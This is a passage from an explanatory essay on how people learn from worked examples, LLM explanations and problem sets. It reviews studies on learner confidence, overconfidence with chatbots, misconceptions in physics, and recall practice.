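Trying first can also waste a beginner's time. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some students learn algebra by solving problems, while others spent part of the time studying worked examples, which show every step of the solution. The second group learned in less time and afterwards solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes.

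Sweller explained this by the limits of working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. A beginner who doesn't know the method has to search for it, which leaves little attention for noticing what kind of problem it is and what kind of step solves it. A worked example removes the search. LLMs are good at producing worked examples, and a learner can ask for a new one at any time.

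However, Sweller and Cooper found this benefit only for problems with the same structure as the examples. Studying how to solve for *a* in one type of equation did not help students with another type; they had learned a method without learning when to use it.

Worked examples also lose their advantage as people learn. In 2001 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that inexperienced trade apprentices learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but the reverse was true after further training. For someone who already knows the method, reading every step is extra work. An attempt may have helped Kumar's participants because they were adults practising the kind of mathematics they had probably seen at school, whereas someone who has never seen an equation would not know where to start.

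How a person reads an example also matters. In a small study in 1989, Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded physics students talking aloud as they studied worked examples. The students who later solved the most problems had explained the steps to themselves, saying why a force pointed one way or what would happen if a surface had friction. They also noticed more often when they didn't understand. The weaker students mostly reread or paraphrased the text.

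Danielle McNamara and colleagues (1996) found that the text that teaches a student best depends on what the student already knows. They wrote four versions of a text about heart disease for school students. The fullest version spelled out how each sentence connected to the last and used headings and extra sentences to show how the sections fitted together. The sparsest did neither. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the fullest version. Students who knew more did better with the sparsest on questions that required inference or problem solving and on a task in which they sorted related ideas.

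The gaps helped the second group because those students had to fill them and knew enough to do so. In Kintsch's terms, the extra work improved their situation model, meaning their understanding of what the text describes, but did little for their memory of the text itself. Students who knew nothing about the heart could only skip over the gaps.

The possible benefit of leaving gaps in a text isn't a reason for teachers to write badly. In 2007 Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara reported that only knowledgeable students with weaker reading skills gained from the gaps. Knowledgeable students who were skilled readers did better with the fuller text, presumably because they ask themselves how ideas connect even when the text tells them. Their experiment found differences mainly on questions about what the text stated, whereas the 1996 study found them on inference questions. So it is fairly certain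 that beginners need the connections, and much less certain that gaps help anyone else.

An LLM usually spells out every step unless the reader asks it not to, which suits beginners. A reader who knows the basics can ask for an outline and supply the reasons, or ask the model to stop before the last step. Telling the model one's level of education may not be enough to get a suitable explanation. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer "why" questions for people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Judges guessed the intended level correctly half the time, against 79% for explanations the researchers had picked from websites. Most of GPT-4's answers seemed to be for high-school readers. Newer models may do better, and the judges rated how well the explanations fitted, not what anyone learned from them.

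Lehmann and colleagues found that an LLM helped stronger students more than weaker ones, the opposite of what one would expect if explanations help beginners most. Among students who scored at or below the median on the first test, those with AI scored about one question lower at the end than those without it who had completed the same number of exercises. Students who began above the median gained from the AI. In their July draft, Contractor and Reyes also reported larger gains among students with better grades and admission-test scores. Both findings compare subgroups within small experiments. One possible reason for the pattern is that students need to know something about a subject to ask a useful question about it, but need no knowledge to ask an LLM to "solve this."

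### Explanations that are wrong

These experiments mostly used correct explanations. LLMs also make mistakes, and learners are poorly equipped to catch them. Suppose a chatbot had told Peter that the open refrigerator would cool the room because the motor turns electrical energy into cold. Joan would have noticed the error because she understands that energy has to go somewhere, but Peter would have found that the explanation agreed with what he already thought.

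In their second experiment, Kumar and colleagues gave some people GPT-4 explanations with arithmetic mistakes and wrong final answers. They learned less than people who read correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that some kinds of error may do less harm than people had thought.

This is plausible for arithmetic. An explanation that sets up the right equation and then writes 7 × 8 = 54 still shows the reader a method to use on the next problem. In the false explanation of the refrigerator, the mistake is in the method. If Peter learned that motors turn electricity into cold, he would get the next question wrong too, and probably feel surer of his answer. Kumar's result therefore doesn't show that wrong explanations are harmless in subjects where the explanation is what students need to learn.

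Explanations seem to make it harder for readers to notice when an AI's answer is wrong. In a 2026 study, people judged AI answers that they had no means of checking. Some also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Others saw a summary of the trace or an explanation that the model wrote afterwards. Reasoning traces and explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong.

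Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and a reader accepts 60% of its answers, right or wrong, when they come without explanations. The reader then believes 54 true answers and 6 false ones. If explanations raise acceptance to 80% for right and wrong answers alike, the reader believes 72 true answers and 8 false ones. Gaining 18 true beliefs and 2 false ones is worthwhile if the mistakes are minor. But one in ten accepted answers is still false, and the reader is no better at telling which.

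People did get better at this in one condition of the experiment, when they saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer. The researchers measured whether people accepted answers, not what they remembered or could do later, so this is evidence about trust more than learning. In *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving* (2026), Kubilay and Mumcu describe a trial they designed that could connect the two. It varies when students aged 16 to 18 get an AI's solution and whether the solution is correct, then has them do a second task without AI.

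A learner can ask a chatbot for arguments for and against almost any claim. Peter could have asked for the best arguments that an open refrigerator cools the room and that it warms it. He would still have had to weigh them himself, using the figures he already knew.

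## How well chatbot users judge what they have learned

At Middlebury, students who had studied with ChatGPT estimated fairly accurately how much it had raised their scores, while the German programming students who had used GPT-3.5 rated their learning somewhat higher than their results justified. Researchers who studied confidence itself also disagree. Some report that chatbot users badly overrate themselves, and others that confidence follows results closely. But they asked about different things at different times, and their tests required very different amounts of understanding.

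### Asking ChatGPT or reading the same text

In Chile, Ivan Aslanov, Ernesto Guerra and Patricio Felmer adapted Rozenblit and Keil's zipper experiment to include a chatbot. They asked 102 university students why leap years exist, how glass is made, how zippers work and why the Moon has phases. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned explanations that the researchers had generated in advance. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third got no explanation (Aslanov and Felmer, 2025, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*).

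Each student rated, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation they could give, then wrote one and rated it. The researchers measured the illusion of explanatory depth as the drop from the first rating to the second. The drop was largest among the students who had asked ChatGPT, 0.54 points larger than among the readers and 0.90 points larger than among those who got nothing.

Two independent graders then marked the written explanations from 1 to 4. According to El Ciudadano's *Engaging with ChatGPT May Enhance Learning Illusions in University Students* (2026), the ChatGPT group averaged 2.47, the readers 2.75 and the group with no explanation 1.8. The ChatGPT group also wrote shorter answers than the readers, about 44 words compared with 60.

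*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, compares two of the students' self-ratings, and a fall from one to the other does not measure the gap between confidence and grades. Its title nonetheless suggests that the students who used the chatbot were more confident and did worse, and a November 2026 newspaper report, El Día's *Estudiar usando ChatGPT genera una falsa sensación de conocimiento*, says so directly. The group with no explanation wrote the worst answers but had the smallest fall in self-rating, presumably because they had expected little of themselves.

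Students who write a worse explanation should lower their rating further. The ChatGPT group's ratings fell by 0.54 more than the other group's, which is 9% of the range of the 1-to-7 scale, and its grades were 0.28 lower, which is 9% of the range of the 1-to-4 scale. The match may be a coincidence, since the scales weren't designed to be comparable. But if both groups began equally confident, the chatbot users were overconfident before writing, then noticed that their explanations were worse and corrected their ratings by about the right amount.

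It is also unclear what caused the difference. Unlike the readers, the ChatGPT users had asked for their explanations and knew they came from ChatGPT. Perhaps they read less carefully because they trusted the source or felt they could ask again. The test also favoured good memory, because it asked students for the explanations they had just read. The readers' answers stayed closer to the original wording, so some of their advantage may come from recitation.

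### Scores achieved with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 adults in the United States solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT open beside them. Participants had to send it at least one message per problem and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved "using the AI", how many ChatGPT would have solved on its own, and how many they would have solved without it.

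| Out of 20 problems | Estimate afterwards | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Person with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Person without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 9.5 |

The actual average for ChatGPT alone comes from 100 runs of the model. The average for people without ChatGPT comes from 3,543 people who took the same test in an earlier study. The paper summarizes its result as a three-point gain and a four-point overestimate, though both are close to three and a half points.

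People overestimated ChatGPT's performance by even more than they overestimated their joint result with it. According to Aalto University's account of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most people rarely sent more than one message about a problem, and they often pasted it in and accepted the answer. Someone who hands in ChatGPT's answers and is asked to estimate their own score is therefore mostly estimating how good ChatGPT is. If a newer model solved nearly all 20 problems, the overestimate would almost disappear, even though nobody had become better at judging themselves.

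The table also contains a result that favours chatbot users. Before starting, people expected to solve 11.6 problems without AI, and after 20 problems with ChatGPT they still expected to solve 11.6. They were probably too optimistic, but working with ChatGPT hadn't made them more optimistic.

Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right (82 on average) than when they were wrong (77). The AUC, which is the chance that a person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is what a coin toss would give. Doubling the AUC and subtracting one gives an approximate gamma, another measure of how well confidence tracks correctness. Here it is about 0.24, close to the average for people judging, with no AI involved, which of several texts they have understood.

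In a second experiment with 452 people, the researchers collected their own comparison group without AI, paid people for accurate estimates, and found the same pattern. People who knew more about how AI works overestimated the score they got with it slightly more. However, nobody in either experiment was trying to learn anything, and nobody was tested afterward without ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues therefore show that people misjudge work they do with an AI, but not whether they misjudge what they learn from one.

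### Tutors, textbooks and small talk

In *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026), Yong, Estey and Nacenta tested what 12 students could do without help after learning with it. The students came from a second-year algorithms course at the University of Victoria in Canada. Each attended three sessions of about 90 minutes and learned a different topic in each, such as finding the shortest path through a network. They watched a lecture video and then worked on a programming exercise with support from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in one session, an interactive animation of the algorithm in another, and a human tutor in the third.

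The quiz at the end asked students to trace the algorithm by hand, adapt it to a variation of the problem, work out its running time, describe awkward cases and compare it with an algorithm they already knew. A student who could only repeat the lecture would have struggled with most of this. Scores were highest after the tutor and lowest after Copilot. The researchers also measured self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can achieve a goal, before and after each session. It rose most after the animation, less after Copilot and least after the tutor.

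The students learned most from the tutor but gained the least confidence from it, perhaps because the tutor's questions showed them what they didn't know. Their confidence didn't simply reflect which help they liked best, since they preferred the tutor overall and ranked the animation last. They also filled in the second self-efficacy questionnaire after the quiz, when they had already seen the questions they couldn't answer.

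With only 12 students, a few bad quizzes could change the order. The tutor was also the researcher who had recorded the lectures, so he probably knew better than Copilot what the students needed. The questionnaire covered skill with algorithms in general, while the quiz covered one algorithm, so a student could reasonably feel better prepared for the course after a session and still do badly on that day's quiz. In a larger experiment with 85 participants, *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) also found that people who used an ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot when they had learned least.

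High confidence can be partly justified. For *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 adults who believed at least one popular myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed their most strongly held myth with Claude, which argued against it over three rounds. Another read a textbook-style passage about their myth. A third chatted with Claude about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

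People who discussed their myth with Claude came to believe it less than the textbook readers did, both immediately and ten days later. After two months the two groups were level, and both still believed their myths less than the people who had made small talk with Claude. Confidence afterwards averaged about 80 and 76 in the two groups that talked to Claude and 63 among the readers. Without the small-talk group, the extra confidence of the people who discussed their myth would have looked justified, at least for the first ten days.

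But the people who had made small talk were also much more confident than the readers, and they had learned nothing about the myth. Conversation itself seems to raise confidence, or they may have been rating their confidence about what they had discussed, such as whether they prefer dogs. In either case, the confidence ratings can't show who had learned, so Corbett and Tangen needed the measures of belief to tell the groups apart.

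### Where confidence follows results

In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) found a much closer match. They had 62 people use GPT-5.4 to write something with many practical details, such as an announcement of a lecture by three scholars or an advertisement for a roommate. Immediately afterwards, each person answered four-option questions about the content of their own final draft and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each answer. The researchers collected 1,187 answers.

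Overall, people knew quite well which parts of their draft they had taken in. They got 10% of the questions right when they were least confident and 92% when they were most confident. The 10% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it probably comes from a small number of answers.

Even so, about a third of all their mistakes came with high confidence. This can happen even when people judge their answers well, because they were usually confident. For example, if someone answers 1,000 questions, is very sure about 700 of them, and gets 8% of those wrong, they make 56 confident mistakes. If they also get 112 of the other 300 wrong, a third of their mistakes are confident ones, even though their confidence is a good guide to which answers are right. Anyone about to send out the announcement would still have reason to worry, because an overlooked error in the time of a lecture matters even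 if such errors are rare.

Mei and colleagues had no group that wrote without AI, so their result can't show whether the chatbot made people better or worse at judging what they had learned. Their questions also covered only what the draft stated. The researchers distinguish recognising information from understanding it and from applying it. For example, a person can recognise that a lecture is at two o'clock without understanding its content.

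In *Designing Against Deskilling*, a September 2026 experiment by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 704 people practised fraction arithmetic and then took an unaided test. Most practised with an LLM that offered guidance and gave the full answer only on request, while a comparison group had no AI. People in every group slightly underestimated their scores, and those who had practised with the LLM judged their own performance no less accurately than those who hadn't. The researchers measured this bias separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a good result on one couldn't hide a bad result on the other.

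Between exercises, some people in this experiment also saw messages about how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skills. These messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of a correct test answer by about half, so someone who would otherwise get 50% right would get about 60%. Offering points for using less help changed neither. People's estimates of their ability weren't inflated to begin with, so it seems a learner can rely on a chatbot too much and still judge their own ability quite well.

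Adults can judge their learning of fractions fairly easily, because most have seen fractions before and can tell whether they are stuck. The Middlebury students, who were learning unfamiliar topics, also underestimated how well they had done.

People seem to use their confidence sensibly when deciding whether to consult a chatbot. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7, before and after planning each event. They asked for AI advice more when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI.

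The researchers randomly gave another 300 people either advice or no advice, and getting advice raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI. Everyone who got advice on an event saw the same text, from which the researchers had removed an important step. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step, and the extra confidence did not help people notice it. Colombatto and colleagues didn't test what anyone could plan later without the AI, so that confidence may have been partly justified.

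### The same ranking with a different bias

Some of these results are compatible because one describes bias and another describes relative accuracy. Suppose one group reads about four subjects in a textbook while another asks a chatbot about them. For simplicity, everyone gets the same test scores, and everyone within a group gives the same confidence ratings.

| Subject | Score, both groups | Textbook group's confidence | Chatbot group's confidence |
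|---|---|---|---|
| Tides | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Inflation | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Vaccines | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Refrigerators | 30 | 45 | 65 |

Both groups' scores average 55. The textbook group's confidence also averages 55, so its bias is zero. The chatbot group's confidence averages 75, so its bias is +20 points.

Both groups are right to feel surest of tides and next surest of inflation, but wrong to feel surer of refrigerators than of vaccines. Five of the six possible pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so gamma is (5 − 1) / (5 + 1), or 0.67, in both groups.

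Chatbot users judge themselves well in the sense that their confidence rises with their scores, but on average they are badly overconfident. This gap matters in practice. If people stop studying a subject once they feel at least 60% sure of it, the textbook group will go back to vaccines and refrigerators, its two weakest subjects, while the chatbot group won't go back to anything.

The chatbot group could correct its overestimates by subtracting 20 points from each one. Subtraction would not help people who felt equally sure of every subject, because they still could not tell which subjects they knew least well. Learners should therefore worry more if chatbots make them equally confident in every subject than if chatbots raise their confidence by the same amount in each. No experiment comparing a chatbot with a textbook has yet measured confidence and scores in several subjects and published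 the gamma correlation between them for each group.

### What people were judging

The experiments also differ in whether people could check what they were judging. TraceMind's participants could try to remember whether the draft said two o'clock or three, and trying gave them some evidence of what they knew. A question about a new case gives a learner less evidence, because there is no stored answer to recall and a wrong prediction can come to mind as easily as a right one, as with Peter's immediate answer that the room would cool.

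When people are asked to rate their confidence matters for a similar reason. Mei and colleagues asked after each answer, when people already knew whether they had hesitated, and they judged it well. The Chilean students first rated themselves before trying to explain anything, and writing then made them less sure. But learners decide whether to stop reading before any test, and often no test comes, so ratings made after a test overstate how well they judge their understanding at that point.

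People can also differ in how they interpret a question about how well they understood something. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, distinguishes predicting one's performance on a problem from judging that one has understood an explanation. The second judgment includes an opinion of the explanation itself, so someone who says "I understood that very well" about a chatbot's answer may partly be praising the answer. This is less likely if they are asked how many of ten unseen questions they could answer with the chatbot closed.

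Confidence also depends on how the person uses the chatbot. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) modelled gains in confidence and gains in knowledge separately. When people expressed confusion and asked for help, those who felt able to make sense of complex information became more confident, while those who felt less able became less confident. Averaging the two groups can therefore hide these opposite changes.

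### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, tries to explain the overconfident results with one idea, "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling". Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and Koch means that AI separates things that used to go together, such as how good an essay looks and how skilled its writer is. Beginners could once judge their ability from their essays, because the essays looked like beginners' work. With an LLM, a beginner can hand in an essay that looks like an expert's.

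Koch defines decoupling by three conditions: the quality of what people produce rises much more than their understanding, their opinion of themselves rises with what they produce, and, as a result, their confidence matches their real ability no better than before, or worse. He doesn't claim that this happens to everyone, and he expects less of it among experts and people who get outside feedback.

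There is good evidence for the first condition. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students in which those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. Maier and colleagues report that these students didn't realise they had done worse. But to realise this, they would have had to guess how they would have done on the test if they had practised without the chatbot, which is harder than guessing a score.

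It is doubtful that using a chatbot generally makes people more confident in their own abilities. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people solved more problems with ChatGPT than others had solved alone, yet their estimate of how many they could solve without it stayed at 11.6. At Middlebury, students who had studied with ChatGPT didn't rate their own knowledge any higher than other students did. Colombatto's planners became more confident in themselves after getting advice, so the effect exists in some settings. Koch also cites an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgment rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed, and the change lasted after they stopped working with the AI.

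Koch collected no data of his own, and several of the studies he draws on measured only whether people trust an AI's answers. "Decoupling" is a useful name for mistaking the quality of an AI-assisted essay for one's own ability, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it usually happens when people ask a chatbot to explain something.

### An experiment that would settle it

The Chilean experiment is the best starting point, because its groups got identical explanations. Its main weakness is that participants either asked a chatbot and knew the text came from one, or did neither. Researchers could separate these two factors with four groups. Two would type questions and receive prepared explanations, and two would only read the same explanations. The researchers would tell one group in each pair that the text came from ChatGPT and the other that it came from a textbook.

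Each participant would study eight subjects, which gives 28 pairs to compare and makes each person's gamma much less erratic than it is with four subjects. Before any test, participants would estimate how many questions on each subject they could answer without help. The unaided test would mix questions that the explanation had answered with questions about new cases, and participants would rate their confidence after each answer. The researchers would repeat the test a week later and report bias and gamma separately for each kind of question.

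Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the learning gains from AI in earlier experiments. The Chilean groups had about 34 people each, enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. A fifth group using an ordinary chatbot that answers follow-up questions would also be worth adding, because prepared texts lack much of what makes a chatbot useful to a learner.

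If chatting inflates confidence, the groups that typed questions would expect higher scores than the readers but not get them, whatever the researchers had told them about the source. If trust in ChatGPT is responsible, the readers who believed the text came from ChatGPT would be just as overconfident. If all four groups overestimate themselves equally on the new cases, the cause would be reading clear explanations, whoever or whatever wrote them.

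## Problem sets as a test of understanding

Someone studying alone can test themselves unaided by working the problems at the end of most textbook chapters, or problems a chatbot writes on request. A correct solution is weaker evidence of understanding if the learner could have reached it without understanding the material.

### Matching the surface

Suppose Peter's textbook says that the heat a refrigerator releases equals the heat it takes from its cabinet plus the electrical energy it uses, and works through an example with 200 watts and 100 watts. The exercise below it uses 450 watts and 150 watts. Peter adds them and gets 600 watts, which matches the answer at the back of the book. He has used a correct equation correctly, but he could have done the same if the book were in a language he doesn't read, because he only had to add the two numbers as the example did.

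Beginners often choose a method by what a problem looks like. In 1981 Michelene Chi and two colleagues asked eight undergraduates who had taken a mechanics course and eight doctoral students in physics to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group inclined-plane problems together and spring problems together. The doctoral students sorted by the principle that solves the problem, so they could put an inclined-plane problem and a spring problem together under conservation of energy.

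Textbooks make this habit hard to notice, because nearly all the problems at the end of a chapter on energy need that chapter's method. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught students to find the volumes of four unfamiliar solids. Students who practised one solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, and students who practised them in mixed order got 60%. On a test a week later, the mixed group got 63% and the other group got 20%. The experiment was very small, but the result makes sense, because only mixed practice had made students work out which formula to use for each shape.

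People often fail to apply what they understand because they don't notice that it's relevant. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a tumour with rays, but any ray strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue it passes through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About one person in ten thinks of this without help. Among people who had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once, about three in ten did. When the researchers mentioned that the story might help, about three quarters solved the puzzle, which suggests that many readers had understood the story well enough to use it but hadn't noticed that it applied.

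### A thousand physics problems

Solving many problems doesn't necessarily lead to understanding. In *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, Kim and Pak (2002) studied physics students in Korea who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with the formulas or the mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known misconceptions about basic mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved correlated only weakly with how well they understood the concepts.

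The students' estimates must have been rough, and errors in them would weaken any correlation. Nobody had solved fewer than about 300 problems, so the study can't measure the effect of the first few hundred, which may be large. But a student who has solved 1,000 and still misunderstands force probably needs something other than 500 more of the same kind.

Physics teachers often look for such misconceptions with the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has about 30 questions in everyday language and requires no calculation, and its wrong options match what students commonly believe. In one question, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, and students compare the forces they exert on each other. The forces are equal by Newton's third law, which most physics students can recite, yet many say that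 the truck exerts more force. The collision affects the car more because it has less mass. If the truck weighs ten times as much, the car's speed changes by ten times as much as the truck's.

Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, gave the test to his own students, who did well in his numerical exams. One of them asked whether to answer the way he had taught them or the way they really thought. Mazur then put pairs of questions on the same topic into his exams and described the results in *Peer Instruction* (1997). One question in a pair showed three identical light bulbs in a row, connected to a battery, with a switch that lets the current bypass the third bulb. Students had to say how closing the switch affects the brightness of the bulbs and the current. The third bulb goes out and the other two get brighter, because the battery now pushes current through only two bulbs. The other question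 gave a more complicated circuit and asked students to calculate a current and a voltage.

Most physicists would find the question about the bulbs easier than the numerical question, but Mazur's students averaged about 5 out of 10 on it and about 7 on the numerical one. Many who had calculated the current correctly couldn't say which bulbs would brighten. A student can learn to write down and solve the equations for a circuit without picturing what the current does.

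Teachers also use the inventory to compare courses. In 1998 Richard Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students, and measured each class's gain as a share of what it could still gain:

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class whose average score rises from 40% to 55% has a gain of 15/60, or 0.25. The 14 traditional courses averaged 0.23, and the 48 in which students worked through questions in class and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Instructors had chosen their own methods and sent in their own results, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The inventory also tests only memory once an instructor has gone through its questions in class.

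### Questions that a memorised answer doesn't fit

A problem tests more than matching only if it differs from the examples in something that affects the answer. The simplest way is to change a condition. Suppose a builder sets the open refrigerator into the wall with its back outdoors. It now takes 200 watts from the room and releases the 300 watts outside, so the room cools, as it would with an air conditioner. Someone who has learned only that an open refrigerator warms a room will get this wrong.

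A question can also require reasoning from a result back to its cause. For example, a sealed room has grown steadily warmer all night, and the only machine in it is a refrigerator. Was the refrigerator door open? Nobody can tell from the warmth alone, because a closed refrigerator also warms the room, though usually more slowly.

Textbook problems normally supply exactly the numbers the solution needs, which is a large hint. Leaving one out removes that hint. Suppose a question asks how fast a sealed room containing a running refrigerator gains heat. If it says only that the refrigerator takes 200 watts out of its cabinet, the question has no answer, and the learner should say so. If it gives only the 100 watts of electricity, the answer is 100 watts, because everything else the refrigerator does just moves heat around inside the room. Joan got this figure by subtracting 200 from 300. If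 she now sees that she needed neither number, she understands refrigerators better than she did when the friend asked.

Extreme cases are good for exposing misunderstandings. If the refrigerator were so efficient that it needed hardly any electricity, the sealed room would hardly warm, but it would never cool. Peter, who thinks a refrigerator makes cold, would expect a more efficient one to cool the room more.

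### The coin and the counters

Some mistaken rules give the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another, so questions work better in pairs. Means imagined a student who knew that earlier coin flips don't affect the next one and wrongly applied this to a bag from which four red counters had been taken.

Another student might believe that luck evens out, so that tails is due after four heads. This belief, the gambler's fallacy, gives the wrong answer for the coin but the right one for the bag, where blue is more likely. Means's student would get the coin right and the bag wrong, so a teacher would need to ask both questions to catch both students' mistakes.

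The pair is easy to extend. If someone returns each counter to the bag and shakes it before the next draw, red and blue are equally likely each time, like heads and tails with the coin. In another problem, a box holds ten coins, one of which has heads on both sides, and someone takes out a coin without looking and tosses four heads. Earlier tosses don't affect this coin either, but the four heads are evidence about which coin it is. The two-headed coin always gives four heads, and a fair coin does so one time in 16, so the odds that this is the two-headed coin rise from 1:9 to 16:9, which is a 64% chance. The chance of another head is therefore 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.82. A learner who knows only the rule that earlier tosses don't matter will answer one half.

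When a question has only two or three possible answers, learners will often be right by luck. Means suggests asking students for a brief reason with each answer, which helps a teacher tell those who guessed from those who worked it out.

### Tasks after a video

Researchers have compared having learners repeat an explanation with having them apply it. In the two experiments in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, trainee primary-school teachers in Germany watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. It explained that energy changes form, moves from place to place, and is never created or destroyed, and that some of it becomes less useful along the way. Some students then had 30 minutes to re-explain these four properties using the video's examples, which included a bicycle lamp and a diver climbing a tower. Others had to apply the properties to a car driving uphill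 with friction and to a wind turbine that powers a lamp. A control group did neither task.

The students rated how well they thought they had understood on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, ratings fell from 3.60 to 3.30 among students who worked on new cases, while the control group was at 3.59. In the second, ratings fell from 3.57 to 3.21 among students who worked on new cases, about twice the drop among those who repeated the video explanation (3.70 to 3.53).

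Students did not learn more from the new cases. In the first experiment they got 49% right on a 20-question test about energy, compared with 50% for the control group. They had spent half an hour on the task, but nobody corrected their answers before the test. Self-judgments matched scores a little more closely among students who had done the task (a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.21), though a difference of that size between groups of about 90 could easily be chance. The second experiment also tested students a month later, when those who had done either task judged themselves more accurately than those who had only watched. But fewer than half of the students came back, and those who did may have been the keenest.

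### Recalling from memory

Answering questions from memory also teaches. In a 2006 experiment, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages on topics such as the sun and sea otters. The students then either reread a passage or wrote down everything they could remember of it, with no feedback. Five minutes later, rereading led to better recall, with students remembering 81% of a passage's ideas compared with 75%. A week later, students remembered 56% after practising recall and 42% after rereading.

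In a second experiment, some students spent four short periods reading a passage about 14 times. Others read it three or four times in one period and spent the other three periods recalling it. The students who only read were more confident that they would remember the passage, but a week later they recalled 40% of its ideas, compared with 61% for those who had practised recall.

A person who rereads an explanation never practises recalling it without the text, which they will have to do later. But Roediger and Karpicke measured memory for what a passage said, and Peter remembered his sentence perfectly well. Andrew Butler reported in 2010 that repeated testing also helped students more than repeated reading on new questions that required inference, including some about a different subject. Tamara van Gog and John Sweller argued in 2015 that the benefit of testing shrinks, or even disappears,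 when the parts of the material depend heavily on one another, as the steps of a worked solution do. Karpicke and other researchers dispute this. Recall clearly helps learners remember an explanation, but they should still try applying it to a new case.

### Why a problem went wrong

A learner who gets a problem wrong knows that something is missing, but may not know what. In *Textbook problem sets aren't great reading comprehension checks*, Andy Matuschak writes that when he got stuck on problems in a linear algebra textbook, he often couldn't tell whether he had skimmed over an important point in the chapter or just needed to try harder. Persistence wouldn't help if he had missed a point, and rereading would waste time if he hadn't. Even the solution manual didn't always show him which passage to go back to.

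His correct answers also misled him. He finished the problems for one chapter and later found that he couldn't explain its main proof, because none of the problems had depended on it. In a few cases he got an answer by a long calculation when the book had meant him to notice a property from the chapter that gave it almost immediately. He realized this only when he compared each step of his solution with the book's. He thinks problems are naturally better at checking whether a reader knows that something is true than whether they know why it is true or why it matters.

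Before starting a problem set, a learner can test their grasp of the reading by closing the book and writing down what each new term means, what each rule says and when it applies. They need to reread whatever they can't write down. If they still can't solve a problem, they can open the book and try again. In Guerrero and Wiley's experiment, having the passage helped students a great deal with questions about what it stated but hardly at all with questions that required inference. So if opening the book helps the learner solve the problem, they had probably missed or forgotten something in the text. If it doesn't, they probably know the facts and need practice using them, starting with an easier problem or a worked example.

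Means's student, for instance, could try to recall why earlier tosses don't affect the next one. A student who can't say that tossing leaves the coin unchanged should go back to the explanation. One who can say it, but didn't think to check whether drawing counters changes what is in the bag, should try more problems, including some in which earlier outcomes change the odds and some in which they don't. If no problem covers a proof or reason, the learner can try to explain it unaided, as Matuschak eventually did.

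### Agreeing with a solution

Many people who get stuck on a problem now ask a chatbot for the solution, read it, and agree with every line. Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. The chatbot rewrites 8,051 as 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone who remembers some school algebra can check these steps in under a minute. The hard part was noticing that 8,051 is a square minus a smaller square, which the reader never had to do.

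A reader checking a solution only has to decide whether each step follows from the one before, while someone solving the problem has to choose each step from many equally correct ones, most of which don't lead to a solution. As with Koriat and Bjork's word pairs, the choice looks obvious once it is written down.

The reader could close the solution and try 4,891, and would probably succeed, because it is nearly the same problem (4,900 − 9, or 67 × 73). A better test is 7,999, where no nearby square helps. It is 8,000 − 1, or 20³ − 1³, and a difference of two cubes also factorises, here into 19 × 421. The reader has a chance if they learned from the solution to look for a nearby number that makes the difference easy to factorise, but will be stuck if they learned only to look for a square.

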